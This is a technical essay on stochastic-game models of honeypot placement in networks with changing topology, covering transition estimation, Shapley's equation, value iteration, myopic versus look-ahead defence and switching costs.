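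In *Spatial-Temporal Graph Representation Learning for Tactical Networks Future State Prediction*, Liu, Albrethsen and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test on military movement. They simulated the radio links of a 24-node tank company from Anglova, a NATO planning scenario, and trained a neural network to predict which pairs of nodes would have a link at the next step. Its accuracy was 91.9% with one past step, 97.9% with two and 99.2% with five. The improvement suggests that the current network doesn't contain everything relevant to predicting the next one. However, this evidence is weaker than it looks because they split their data at random instead of by time, so some test cases came from moments very close to training cases.

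The tanks also moved in platoons, so their links tended to form and break in groups, and at one point a hill cut many of them off from one another. These grouped changes are a more serious problem for the 2023 model than the role of history. If a whole platoon leaves, a model that removes one node per stage needs several stages to remove it, and until then the defender plays on graphs that the network never had.

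Data on people's movements also show memory. *Temporal networks with node-specific memory* (Clemente, Tessone and Garlaschelli, 2023) analyzes 244 daily snapshots of Bluetooth contacts among 92 people at MIT, comparing their real order with 1,000 random shuffles of the days. For about 97% of the people, significantly more contacts persisted from one day to the next in the real data than in the shuffled data. The proportion was the same at gaps of two and three days, whereas in a Markov process the effect should fade. Clemente and colleagues conclude that the raw record "deviates significantly from being Markovian", but add that sudden changes in routine may explain part of this. If so, a defender could use a separate set of transition probabilities for each period between changes.

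The gaps between contacts offer another test. If a broken link returns with the same probability at every step, the gaps follow a geometric distribution, the discrete version of the exponential. According to *Modeling Human Mobility and its Applications in Routing in Delay-Tolerant Networks* (2013), real gaps follow a power law up to some threshold and become exponential only beyond it. Under a power law, the longer two devices have been apart, the longer they are likely to stay apart. But *The heterogeneity of inter-contact time distributions* found that an exponential distribution fitted better for many individual pairs on the Dartmouth campus. Both findings can be true, because pooling many pairs with different average gaps can produce something like a power law even if each pair's gaps are exponential. This is a good reason to estimate separate probabilities for each node or pair.

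When topology changes depend on the past as well as the current state, adding information to the state can restore the Markov property. *Flooding Time in Opportunistic Networks under Power Law and Exponential Inter-Contact Times* (2011) gives each pair of devices a hidden condition, "home" or "not home", with a different chance of contact in each. A military model might record whether the column is marching or dispersed. A single label of this kind for the whole network doubles the number of states, and the players must be able to observe it.

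### Estimating the probabilities from data

Clemente and colleagues' formulas estimate a link's transition probabilities from only two quantities, the share of snapshots in which the link is present (p) and the share in which it is present both then and in the next snapshot (q). An existing link survives with probability q/p, and an absent link appears with probability (p − q)/(1 − p). For example, a link that is present 40% of the time, and in two successive snapshots 30% of the time, survives with probability 0.75 and appears with probability 0.17.

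The average link lifetime and average number of neighbours can be enough to estimate the transition probabilities of links. Whitbeck, Conan and Dias de Amorim (2009), in *Performance of Opportunistic Epidemic Routing on Edge-Markovian Dynamic Graphs*, used records from a rollerblading tour whose participants carried Bluetooth devices that scanned every 15 seconds. The average link lasted 26.18 seconds, so it broke with probability 15/26.18 = 0.57 per 15-second step. Each device had 4.75 neighbours on average, which implies that an absent link appeared with probability 0.05 per step. With these probabilities, the model predicted that small messages would spread more successfully than they did in the real data. An attacker who moves from host to host spreads in much the same way, so a model with independent links may overstate the attacker's reach.

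The defender also has to specify how long a stage lasts, because a probability like μ = 0.5 has no meaning otherwise. More than half of the links on the tour lasted less than 15 seconds, and the MIT devices scanned only every ten minutes, which is too seldom to catch such links.

Node departures are harder to estimate because they are rarer. A node that leaves with probability 0.03 per stage still has about a 5% chance of staying for 100 stages, so a log of 100 stages without a departure cannot rule out that probability. Sharing parameters between links makes better use of scarce data. In the MIT records, a model with one memory parameter per person scored better than a model with one per pair, once Clemente and colleagues had penalized the number of parameters. *Fundamental limits to identifying node and tie memory in temporal networks* (2026) warns against overinterpreting such fits, because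 ordinary contact data do not record who started each contact, and without that information a persistent pair can look like two persistently active individuals. The paper recommends recording who starts each contact and testing the fitted memory against shuffled data.

Military networks may have no suitable records. *MUST* (2025), which predicts links between drones, relies on simulated movement because realistic data are scarce. In one of its four movement models, the drones follow a common reference point, as a platoon would. A defender could similarly simulate the mission plan many times, derive the attack graph at each stage and count how often one graph follows another. The transition probabilities would then at least reflect the movement patterns. *Formal Methods for Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (2025) also describes models that skip the physical movement and specify the probabilities of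 topology changes directly, but the modeller must still supply those probabilities.

### A network that is redrawn at every stage

In *Farsighted Risk Mitigation of Lateral Movement Using Dynamic Cognitive Honeypots*, Huang and Zhu (2020) model the links in a company network as ordinary connections between users' computers and hosts, such as log-ins and file transfers. At each stage, a link from node i to node j exists with probability β, regardless of what happened in earlier stages, and an attacker at i who tries to use it succeeds with probability λ. Both probabilities can differ between pairs of nodes. Huang and Zhu suggest estimating β from log-in records, such as those published by Los Alamos National Laboratory.

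To follow an attack over time, they build a time-expanded network, with a separate copy of every node for each stage. Each copy is connected to the next copy of the same node, because an attacker who has taken a machine keeps it. This network shows attack paths that no single snapshot contains. In their example, users never connect directly to the host that holds the confidential data, yet an attacker on a user's computer can reach it over several stages by waiting for the right connections. The order of these connections matters, because if two of them swap places, the attacker no longer reaches the host in time.

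The defender does not know whether an intruder is present. At each stage, it picks a machine at random and, if the machine is idle, turns it into a honeypot with a fake connection leading to it. The defender aims to minimize the target's long-term vulnerability, which is the probability that an intruder reaches the target within Δk stages of the first stage. It also weighs the cost of moving honeypots, the risk of disturbing real work and the benefit of being unpredictable. This is an optimization problem rather than a Markov game, because the attacker follows a fixed rule and tries every available link.

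Huang and Zhu's threshold result concerns an intruder whose entry point has no fake connections. Let r be the probability that the intruder captures nothing new from the entry point in a given stage. Huang and Zhu pessimistically assume that once the intruder holds a second machine, the target is compromised. If the entry point has no direct link to the target, the long-term vulnerability is at most 1 − r^Δk. In the five-node example, suppose that each link is available and exploitable with probability 0.1 per stage. Then r = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Over ten stages (Δk = 9), the bound is 0.85, while the true probability of reaching a target is 0.56.

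For any fixed r below 1, the bound approaches 1 as the attack goes on. Huang and Zhu therefore let r depend on the duration and give the threshold as 1 − m/Δk, where m is a positive constant much smaller than Δk. They conclude that at or above this threshold, a target with no direct link from the entry point has zero vulnerability even over an unlimited time. This does not follow from their own limits when r equals the threshold, because the bound then tends to 1 − e^(−m), which is 0.63 for m = 1. The bound falls to zero only if r approaches 1 faster than 1 − m/Δk does.

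Keeping the bound below 10% with Δk = 100 requires r to be at least 0.9989, so the intruder must fail in all but about one stage in a thousand. With Δk = 10, 0.9895 is enough. The defender can shorten the window by forcing everyone to change passwords more often, which makes stolen credentials useless and may be easier than making each connection ten times harder to exploit.

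## Discounted payoffs and the zero-sum equilibrium

A defender who knows the states, stage games and transition probabilities can calculate the value of a whole engagement from any starting graph. Let V(s) be the expected discounted sum of the defender's payoffs, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, when play starts in state s. The expectation is over both the players' random choices and the random changes of graph. If the defender gets the same payoff R at every stage forever, the sum is R/(1 − γ), which is ten times R when γ = 0.9. In the five-node example, the graph without node 1 has a stage value of 107, so with this γ it is worth 1,070 if it never changes again. The graph without node 2 has a stage value of 907, so it is worth 9,070 if it never changes.

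### What the discount factor represents

Economists usually interpret γ as a measure of impatience. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives the standard formula γ = 1/(1 + r), where r is the interest rate per stage. Discounting for interest makes little sense in an intrusion, since at 10% a year and 15 minutes per stage, γ would be 0.999997. A defender with γ = 0.9 would count a loss one hour away as 66% of the same loss now. That is reasonable only if later losses matter less for some reason other than interest, for example because the network holds a battle plan that will soon be worthless to the enemy.

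The discount factor γ is usually better read as the probability that the engagement continues after each stage. An attack may end because the intruder gives up, the column reaches its destination or everyone changes passwords. On this reading, the engagement lasts 1/(1 − γ) stages on average, which is ten for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for γ = 0.99. A defender can estimate this length from past incidents. If impatience and a chance of ending both apply, their factors multiply, so 0.95 for each gives about 0.90. The value of γ also depends on the length of a stage, since 0.9 per hour is the same as 0.974 per quarter of an hour.

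In Shapley's original games, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes them, the chance of the game ending could vary. Using a single γ means assuming that an attack is as likely to end after the intruder hits a honeypot as after the intruder reaches the target without hitting one, which is wrong if the defender evicts the intruders it catches.

### Shapley's equation

Suppose both players already know what every state will be worth from the next stage onwards. They then face a one-shot game in which each entry is the payoff now plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The current state must be worth the value of that game:

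V(s) = val[ R(s, d, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, d, a) V(s′) ].

Here val is the value of the matrix game with the placements d as rows and the paths a as columns, which the single-stage linear program can compute. The sum runs over all possible next states s′. Sayed and colleagues (2023) use the same equation but write the immediate payoff as a function of the next state as well. Their payoff formula doesn't include the next state, so the two versions agree.

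There is one equation for each state, and the unknown values appear on both sides. Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, gives a short proof that the system has exactly one solution. Take any guess at the values, put it into the right-hand side and use the result as the next guess. Now compare two guesses that differ by at most e in any state:

1. The expected value of the next state is an average, so it differs by at most e.
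2. Each entry of the matrix game therefore differs by at most γe.
3. The value of a matrix game cannot move by more than its entries do, because any pair of mixed strategies yields an average of the entries. The new guesses therefore differ by at most γe.

The equation has at most one solution. The update leaves any solution unchanged, so two different solutions would stay the same distance apart, which is impossible if the update shrinks every distance. There is also at least one solution, because repeating the update from any starting guess produces smaller and smaller changes, and the limit satisfies the equation.

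The proof must also show that the players can secure these values. Suppose the defender plays an optimal mixed strategy of the matrix game for s whenever state s occurs. Whatever the attacker does, the expected payoff at this stage plus γ times the expected value of the next state is at least V(s). The same inequality holds at the next stage with weight γ, at the one after with weight γ², and so on. Adding these inequalities cancels the values of all later states, so the expected total discounted payoff is at least V(s). The attacker can hold the defender to V(s) by the same argument.

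This also explains why the optimal strategies can be stationary. The argument holds however much the opponent remembers, so an attacker gains nothing by remembering every past stage against a defender whose optimal strategy depends only on the current graph.

Small mistakes add up, however. Sorin shows, in effect, that a mixture that falls short of the value of each state's matrix game by at most ε loses at most ε/(1 − γ) over the whole engagement. The faulty strategy that Sayed and colleagues printed for the graph without node 1 reaches this limit. It guarantees −118 per stage instead of 107, a shortfall of 225, so with γ = 0.9 it guarantees −1,180 in total instead of 1,070, a shortfall of 2,250.

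### The value of the five-node network

Take γ = 0.9 and μ = 0.5, and treat the two graphs with one node missing as terminal states. Under the 2023 formula, node 1 leaves with probability 0.2766 per stage and node 2 with probability 0.2234. These probabilities do not depend on the players' actions, so the future adds the same amount to all fifteen entries of the full graph's payoff table. Adding a constant to every entry raises the value of a matrix game by that constant and leaves the optimal mixtures alone, a fact that matters a great deal for whether looking ahead is worth the trouble. Shapley's equation for the full graph becomes

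V = −126.33 + 0.9 × (0.5V + 0.2766 × 1,070 + 0.2234 × 9,070).

The known terms on the right add up to 1,963.7, and moving 0.45V to the left gives 0.55V = 1,963.7, so V ≈ 3,570. At the full graph, the future is worth 3,697, and the defender loses 126 in the current stage.

The full graph is thus worth 3,570 to the defender, even though the defender loses 126 per stage on it. The stages on the full graph contribute −230 of this value, and the chance of ending up without node 1 contributes 484. The remaining 3,316 comes from the chance of ending up without node 2, where the attacker has to keep attacking at a loss. If the attacker may stay out, the full graph is worth about −240, so the sign of the value depends on whether the attacker is forced to attack.

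The transition formula has a smaller but still noticeable effect. The value drops from 3,570 to 2,828 with the scaled 2026 probabilities, which make node 2 less likely to leave.

### Value iteration

The proof also provides a way to calculate the values. Value iteration starts with any guess, usually zero everywhere, and repeatedly applies the update to every state. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, explain it by imagining players who have reached the last stage, where only the immediate payoff counts. One stage earlier, the players add the discounted value of the last stage to the immediate payoff, and so on backwards. Starting from zero, n iterations give the exact value of an engagement that lasts n stages.

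For the full graph, the second iteration is −126.3 + 0.9 × (0.5 × (−126.3) + 0.2766 × 107 + 0.2234 × 907) ≈ 26.

| Iteration | Full graph | Node 1 gone | Node 2 gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −126 | 107 | 907 |
| 2 | 26 | 203 | 1,723 |
| 3 | 282 | 290 | 2,458 |
| 4 | 567 | 368 | 3,119 |
| 5 | 848 | 438 | 3,714 |
| 10 | 1,951 | 697 | 5,907 |
| 20 | 3,006 | 940 | 7,967 |
| 50 | 3,546 | 1,064 | 9,023 |
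| Limit | 3,570 | 1,070 | 9,070 |

Each iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If no stage value exceeds M in absolute value, starting from zero gives an initial error of at most M/(1 − γ), and the error after n iterations is at most γⁿM/(1 − γ). Here M is 907 and γ is 0.9, so the bound is 9,070 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 1 after 87 iterations. For any M, with γ = 0.9, 22 iterations cut the error to a tenth and 44 to a hundredth.

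In practice the true values are unknown, so a stopping rule has to use the changes between iterations. The remaining error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the last iteration. For γ = 0.9 this bound is nine times the change, so stopping when the values change by less than 1 may leave an error of almost 9.

### Working backwards through the removals

When nodes only leave, the defender can solve the game more quickly by backward induction on the finite tree of removals. The game can never return to a graph it has left, so each graph's value depends only on itself and on smaller graphs. The defender can solve the terminal graphs first, then the graphs one removal above them, and continue up to the full graph. The calculation of 3,570 above used this method. It needed no iterations, because dividing by 1 − γμ, or 0.55, accounted for the chance of staying on the same graph. The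 method fails if hosts can come back, because the game can then return to earlier graphs.

Limiting the number of removals is different from limiting the number of stages. In the example, the full graph has a value of 26 with a two-stage lookahead, but 3,570 if one removal is allowed and the remaining graph then generates payoffs forever.

The algorithm printed in the 2023 paper is backward induction. It generates the graphs level by level to a chosen depth, solves each graph's stage game, and then computes the strategies from the deepest level upwards. Sayed and colleagues call the method Q-minimax and describe their experiments as an extension of Q-learning that repeatedly updates a table of values for each combination of state, placement and path. These updates use the known transition probabilities, so they are value iteration. In their 2026 paper, they likewise describe the code as minimax-Q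 value iteration on a tree of limited depth, and call the solution approximate.

They report that the value of a sample state settled in fewer than 15 iterations. If γ = 0.9 and all values start at zero, a fifth of the original error can remain after 15 iterations. Such fast convergence is easier to explain if the terminal graphs had their full values from the start. In the five-node example, the error for the full graph is then multiplied by 0.45 at each iteration and falls below 1 after 11 iterations. A smaller γ would also explain the speed.

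### Learning the values from play

Littman's minimax-Q, published in 1994, does without the transition probabilities. As Ozdaglar and colleagues describe it, the player keeps an estimate Q(s, d, a) of the total discounted payoff from playing d against a in state s. After each stage, the player sees the payoff R and the next state s′ and makes the change

Q(s, d, a) ← Q(s, d, a) + β × (R + γ val[Q(s′)] − Q(s, d, a)),

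where β is a step size between 0 and 1. The next state that actually occurs stands in for the average over all possible next states.

Suppose the estimate for a honeypot on 1→3 against the path 0→1→3 is 0 and β = 0.1. The defender earns 907. If node 1 then leaves, the update target is 907 + 0.9 × 1,070 = 1,870, and the estimate moves to 187. If node 2 leaves instead, the target is 9,070 and the estimate moves to 907. Over many trials, the targets average to the correct figure, 4,604, once the value of the full graph is also correct.

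The estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if β shrinks at a suitable rate and every combination of state and actions occurs infinitely often. A real network whose nodes only leave cannot meet the second condition. With μ = 0.5, the five-node network stays a full graph for two stages on average, and the full graph alone has fifteen pairs of placement and path, so the defender would need a simulator that can restart the network many times. Value iteration is simpler if the simulator's designer can write down the transition probabilities. Minimax-Q makes more sense when the simulator can produce movements but nobody can list their probabilities.

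The method also assumes that the defender sees which path the attacker took. A defender who detects intruders only at honeypots would not have this information after the stages that went worst, in which the attacker avoided every honeypot.

### Average payoffs

Instead of discounting, the players can care about the average payoff per stage over a very long time. To compare the two criteria, multiply the discounted value by 1 − γ, which turns it into a weighted average per stage. (Renault and Sorin build this factor into the payoff and use λ for 1 − γ. Renault calls λ the discount factor, so a small "discount factor" there means a patient player.) For the full five-node graph, the results are:

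| γ | Discounted value | Value per stage | Iterations to cut the error to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 3,570 | 357 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 45,275 | 453 | 459 |
| Limit as γ approaches 1 | unbounded | 464 | – |

The limit of 464 is the average payoff, which equals 107 times the probability that node 1 is the one to leave (0.553) plus 907 times the probability that node 2 is (0.447). The −126 does not affect this average because the network spends only a finite time on its full graph, and a finite time has no weight in an infinite average. A defence that was careless until the first departure would score just as well. The average payoff is therefore a bad criterion for a single intrusion, in which the first few stages may decide everything, and discounting is the natural choice.

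The average payoff suits a network that defenders protect indefinitely against successive attacks, provided that its graphs recur, as they do when log-ins come and go every day. Suppose that in the five-node network a departed node rejoins with probability 0.5 per stage, and that nothing else changes while it is away. The network then spends half its time as a full graph, and the average payoff is 169 from any starting graph. The discounted value still depends on the starting graph. With γ = 0.9, it is 140 per stage from the full graph and 279 from the graph without node 2. Neither criterion is ideal for a mission of known length. The defender can instead work backwards from the final stage, and the optimal strategy then generally depends on how many stages are left.

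Average payoffs are harder to analyze because the shrinking argument fails at γ = 1. Shapley assumed that play ends. Hoffman and Karp dropped that assumption in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966), which gives a convergent algorithm for games that never end. They proved that such a game has a value if it is irreducible, which roughly means that every state keeps recurring. Bewley and Kohlberg showed in 1976 that, for games with finitely many states and actions, the value per stage approaches a limit as γ approaches 1, and the average over n stages approaches the same limit as n grows. Such results are scarce for games with infinitely many states, according to *Random Zero-Sum Dynamic Games on Infinite Directed Graphs*. But a network with finitely many hosts and exploits has finitely many attack graphs.

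The value per stage can converge slowly as γ approaches 1. In one of Renault's examples, it equals 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)), which tends to 1 but is only 0.76 at γ = 0.9 and comes within 0.01 of the limit only at about γ = 0.9999. A discounted model with a high γ can therefore be a poor substitute for an average-payoff model.

As the discount factor γ approaches 1, a game's optimal strategies can converge to one that performs badly, even if the game's value stays the same. In a game called the Big Match, player 1 has one action that lets play continue and one that fixes the payoff forever. While play continues, player 1 gets 1 if player 2 chooses right and 0 if player 2 chooses left. The irreversible action fixes the payoff at 1 if player 2 chooses left and at 0 otherwise. The value is 1/2 for every discount factor. With γ = 0.9, player 1 secures it by taking the irreversible action with probability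 1/11 at each stage. As γ approaches 1, that probability falls to zero, and a player who never takes the irreversible action gets nothing from an opponent who always chooses left. Any fixed positive probability also fails, because player 1 will eventually fix the payoff at 0 against an opponent who always chooses right.

Blackwell and Ferguson solved this problem in 1968 with a strategy that requires a memory of past play. If player 2 has chosen right m more times than left, player 1 takes the irreversible action with probability 1/(m + M + 1)², where M is a large constant. This guarantees player 1 nearly 1/2 in the long run. In *Stochastic games have a value* (1982), Mertens and Neyman extended the result to every game with finitely many states and actions. The player divides the game into blocks, follows an optimal discounted strategy in each, and adjusts the discount factor between blocks.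 This strategy comes close to the value in every sufficiently long game, so the player doesn't need to know when the game will end.

The Big Match is difficult because a player's action changes the state. When neither player's actions affect the transitions, playing the equilibrium of each stage game is optimal for both average and discounted payoffs, so the defender can use the same stationary strategy under either criterion.

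## When anticipating a topology change alters the defence

A defender who can move honeypots freely gains nothing by planning for topology changes that neither player controls. A myopic policy plays the equilibrium of the current stage game and ignores future states, while a look-ahead policy takes the probabilities and payoffs of those states into account. In the 2023 model of Sayed and colleagues, neither player controls the transitions and there is no penalty for moving honeypots, yet look-ahead did better in their simulations.

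### Why the future drops out

Shapley's equation adds the discounted future value, γ Σ P(s′ | s, d, a) V(s′), to each entry of the stage game's payoff matrix. When neither player's action affects the transitions, this term is the same number, K(s), in every entry. It therefore shifts the expected payoff of every pair of mixed strategies by K(s), and both players rank their strategies as they would in the stage game alone.

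In the five-node example, a honeypot on 1→3 is worth 907 + K against the path 0→1→3 and −643 + K against 0→2→3, a difference of 1,550 for any K.

A more direct argument, which doesn't use the Markov property, shows that the result depends little on the model. If the defender always plays its equilibrium mixture for the current graph, its expected payoff at each stage is at least the value of that stage's game. The attacker can hold the payoff to that value by playing its own equilibrium mixture. The value of the whole engagement is therefore the expected discounted sum of the stage values. Even if both players know that a patrol has orders to leave at noon, the best placement at eleven is still the one for the graph at eleven.

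The probabilities of topology changes therefore affect the engagement's value but not where the honeypots go. The 2023 and 2026 transition formulas give the full graph different values but the same mixture of placements. The 2023 paper's seven-node tree, in which nodes 4 and 6 will probably leave, is also a misleading argument for planning ahead. The attacker can still use the paths through those nodes today, so the defender should guard them.

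Besides uncontrolled transitions, the result requires that the payoff depend only on the current graph and the current actions, and that an action at one stage not rule out any later action or reduce its payoff. A penalty for moving honeypots violates the last condition. The conditions would also fail if the attacker kept a foothold from one stage to the next.

In 2026, Sayed and colleagues trained language models to predict the equilibrium of the current graph and left look-ahead as a possible extension. With their payoff, look-ahead would not improve the placements.

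Myopic play is also optimal under other conditions. Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, requires among other things that each payoff be the sum of a state term and an action term. Attack-graph games do not satisfy this, because the value of a honeypot on 1→3 depends on whether node 1 is still there. *A Note on “Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games”* later showed by example that Sobel's assumptions were slightly too weak. The argument for uncontrolled transitions doesn't rely on those assumptions.

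### A payoff that depends on the next graph

Suppose the immediate payoff did depend on the next state, as the notation of the 2023 paper allows. Each matrix entry would then be

Σ P(s′ | s) R(s, d, a, s′) + K(s).

The defender would have to look one step ahead by averaging over the possible next graphs. Everything beyond that step is still in the constant K(s), so neither γ nor the later graphs affect the placement.

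Such a payoff would make sense if a node could leave after the players had chosen but before the attack was over. Suppose that in the five-node example the attacker's payoff is zero when the attacked path has just broken. With the 2023 probabilities, the path through node 1 survives 72% of the time and the two paths through node 2 each survive 78%. Anticipating the change in this step, the only one that matters, barely alters the defence in this example. The probability of a honeypot on 1→3 falls from 0.311 to 0.307, and the probabilities on 2→3 and 2→4 each rise from 0.344 to 0.346.

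### The 2023 simulations

Sayed and colleagues tested their model on a 20-node network in which the defender chooses among ten placements, each on a single edge, and the attacker chooses among four paths. The defender mixed three of the placements, and the attacker mixed three of the paths.

Sayed and colleagues then compared the attacker's reward under three defences: random, myopic and look-ahead. The look-ahead policy held the attacker to the lowest reward, followed by the myopic policy. This order held for both the full and the compact state space, and as they varied the rewards for capture and escape. In a network of 50 nodes, the myopic and look-ahead policies gave the same result in the terminal state. The look-ahead policy was slightly better one removal earlier, and its advantage was larger at the starting graph. They conclude that a defender should anticipate changes instead of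 reacting to them, and report a greater improvement against an attacker who fails to anticipate the changes.

The advantage over random placement is expected. But if the simulations followed the printed model, the myopic and look-ahead policies should have performed equally well in every case, and an attacker who ignored the future should have done no worse than one who planned ahead.

The most obvious explanation is a reconfiguration cost. According to the abstract, the defender wants to minimize "the cost associated with deception and reconfiguration", and the introduction gives lower reconfiguration costs as a reason to look ahead. The printed payoff includes a cost for each honeypot deployed, but none for moving one. The program may have included a cost for moving, but the defender would then need to know where the honeypot was, so each graph would need up to ten states, one for each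 previous placement. The reported totals of 272 and 19 states don't seem to include these extra states.

A payoff that depends on the next graph would also fit the results of the 50-node test. The myopic policy would lose a little at every stage before the terminal one, so its total loss would grow with the number of stages left, as it did in that test.

Alternatively, the comparison may have counted only the current stage when scoring the myopic policy but included future payoffs when scoring the look-ahead policy. Identical placements would then get different scores. In the five-node example, the attacker's reward on the full graph is 126 for one stage and −3,570 for the whole engagement. The difference would disappear in a terminal state if the program added no future payoffs there.

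Two details suggest that the program did not solve exactly the printed game. First, the strategies themselves took several iterations to converge. With uncontrolled transitions and all values starting at zero, value iteration finds the right mixtures in the first iteration, because later iterations only add a constant to each matrix. Second, two of the four paths run through nodes 5, 11 and 15 and differ only in their target, but the attacker's final mixture uses only one of them. If both targets are worth 100, as in the reference code that the 2026 paper describes, this can't be an equilibrium except by coincidence, because the defender would leave the last edge of the unused path unguarded and the attacker would switch to that path.

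The 2023 paper doesn't give the discount factor, the probability of no change, the costs used in the simulations or the method for adding up the rewards in the comparison. Without these, the size of the reported advantage is hard to interpret, and the comparison is weak evidence that look-ahead helps in the game as printed.

### Adding a reconfiguration cost

An administrator who moves a honeypot may have to take a machine off the network and reconfigure it, and something may fail to restart properly. Suppose each move reduces the defender's payoff by c. The last placement is then part of the state, so the defender's action affects the next state.

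A two-stage version of the five-node example shows the effect of anticipating the change. The first stage uses the full graph, node 2 is certain to leave afterwards, and the second stage uses the remaining graph. As before, γ = 0.9. In the second stage, the attacker's only path is 0→1→3, and a honeypot on 1→3 gives the defender 907. If the honeypot was on an edge of node 2, moving it to 1→3 gives 907 − c and leaving it gives −593, so moving it is better if c is below 1,500. Starting with the honeypot on 1→3 therefore saves the defender c in the second stage, which is worth 0.9c in the first.

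One might expect the defender to put the honeypot on 1→3 a little more often as c rises. In fact, the defender's mixture does not change at all until c reaches about 833:

| c | Defender on 1→3, 2→3, 2→4 | Attacker on 0→1→3, 0→2→3, 0→2→4 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31, 0.34, 0.34 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 690 |
| 400 | 0.31, 0.34, 0.34 | 0.17, 0.41, 0.41 | 442 |
| 800 | 0.31, 0.34, 0.34 | 0.01, 0.49, 0.49 | 194 |
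| 1,000 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 173 |

This is because the saving is the same whichever path the attacker takes. Adding one percentage point to the probability of 1→3, with half a point taken from each of the other two edges, saves the defender 0.009c on average. But it also leaves each path through node 2 less well guarded. The attacker will take one of those paths, which lowers the defender's payoff by 0.005 × 1,500 = 7.5. The shift is therefore worthwhile only if 0.009c exceeds 7.5, which requires c to be more than 833. Above that threshold, every further percentage point is also worthwhile, so the defender places the honeypot on 1→3 with certainty, accepting a first-stage payoff of −643 to be ready for the second stage.

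The attacker's mixture changes continuously because it must leave the defender with no better option. As a honeypot on 1→3 gains future value, the attacker must reduce its immediate value by taking 0→1→3 less often. The probability of taking that path falls as 1/3 − 0.0004c and reaches zero at c = 833.

A myopic defender, who plays the first stage as if moving were free, therefore loses nothing when c is below 833 and loses 103 when c is 1,000. Moving costs of 833 or more are high for this example, in which deploying a honeypot costs 2 and catching an intruder at a target instead of missing it is worth 1,500.

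It also matters how certain node 2 is to leave. If it leaves with the 2023 formula's probability of 0.223, no reconfiguration cost would change the first-stage mixture. The defender can lose at most 1,500 in the second stage from a misplaced honeypot, because with a higher c the defender would leave it where it is. The expected saving from starting on 1→3 is therefore at most 0.9 × 0.223 × 1,500, or about 302. It would have to exceed 750 (0.9 × 833) to change the mixture. For the other graphs that may come next, starting on 1→3 is, if anything, slightly worse.

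Anticipating the change also has no effect on the defence if the attacker can choose to stay out, even when node 2 is certain to leave. The defender's expected payoff in the second stage then lies between −593 and 0, so preparing for that stage is worth at most 0.9 × 593, or about 534.

### The cost of randomising

Reconfiguration costs matter more in a longer engagement, partly because a single move can benefit the defender over many stages. The defender's mixed strategy also requires a new random placement at every stage, and most of those draws require moving the honeypot. This second reason is unrelated to topology.

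Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2021), in *Repeated Games with Switching Costs*, study this problem in a zero-sum game with a fixed payoff table. One player pays a cost, multiplied by a factor c, whenever it changes its action. Their standard example is an inspector who travels between possible illegal dump sites, and they also mention reconfiguring computer systems. The game is equivalent to a Markov game whose state is the last action of the player who pays. It is a single-controller game because only that player influences the state, and that player has an optimal stationary strategy that depends only on its last action. They use the undiscounted average payoff, since pollution tomorrow is as bad as pollution today.

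Their main result is that the game's value is piecewise linear in c. The payer has an optimal strategy that changes only at the boundaries between ranges of c, while the opponent's optimal strategy generally changes within each range too. The two-stage example has the same pattern, with a value of 690 − 0.62c up to c = 833 and 173 above it.

Once the defender fixes a strategy, the attacker's best path in each state doesn't depend on c, because the attacker cannot influence the next state or the moving costs. Each defender strategy therefore gives a payoff equal to a constant minus c times the expected number of moves, which is a straight line in c. The value at each c is the highest of these lines, and only finitely many of them matter, so a defender who knows c only roughly can usually still play optimally. The same reasoning holds when the attack graph changes too, provided that the attacker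 cannot influence the changes.

Tsodikovich and colleagues work through a game in which a player hides in place 1, 2 or 3 each round and loses that amount if the opponent looks there. Without switching costs, the hider uses the places with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. With a cost of c per move, this strategy stays optimal until c reaches 0.71. Above that, a hider in place 1 no longer moves to place 3, and from c = 0.78 a hider who reaches place 1 never leaves it. The searcher's strategy changes at much lower values of c. If the hider was in place 1 in the previous round, the searcher looks there with probability 0.55 at c = 0 and 0.84 at c = 0.5.

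The same approach can be applied to the five-node network if its topology never changes. Suppose the defender uses the same mixture at every stage, regardless of the last placement, and cares about the average payoff. Three strategies are best in different ranges of c:

| Strategy | Average payoff | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| 1→3, 2→3 and 2→4 with probabilities 0.31, 0.34 and 0.34 | −126 − 0.67c | c is below 468 |
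| 0→2 with probability 0.79 and 1→3 with probability 0.21 | −285 − 0.33c | c is between 468 and 944 |
| 0→2 always | −593 | c is above 944 |

The honeypot stays permanently on the edge 0→2 when switching costs are high, although the equilibrium never uses that edge when switching costs are zero. A honeypot there covers two paths, so the defender needs less randomness to protect both. Tsodikovich and colleagues prove that a sufficiently high c always leads to a single fixed action when every change has a cost. Their general bound guarantees this for the five-node network once c reaches 1,500, even if the defender's strategy may depend on the last placement.

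A reconfiguration cost of 500 would change the defence of a network whose topology never changes, but it would not change the first-stage defence in the two-stage example, where a topology change is certain. If look-ahead outperforms a myopic policy in a simulation with reconfiguration costs, part of the advantage may come from moving honeypots less often rather than from predicting the topology. Running the same comparison on a fixed graph would separate the two effects.

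### Ignoring the last placement

The strategies in the table ignore the last placement, although the optimal strategy may use it. In *Security from the Adversary's Inertia*, Wachter, Rass and König (2018) describe this restriction as the security principle that knowing the current configuration should not help an attacker predict the next one. If the defender draws each action independently, the expected switching cost per stage is Σ sᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ, where sᵢⱼ is the cost of switching from action i to action j and xᵢ is the probability of action i.

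The optimal strategies of Tsodikovich and colleagues weaken the case for drawing each placement independently of the last. They already assume an opponent who sees the last action and knows the probabilities of the next one. This opponent can predict the player's next move somewhat better, but the reduction in switching costs outweighs the loss from being predictable. Independent draws are still easier to specify. With ten placements, they need nine probabilities, while a strategy that depends on the last placement needs 90.

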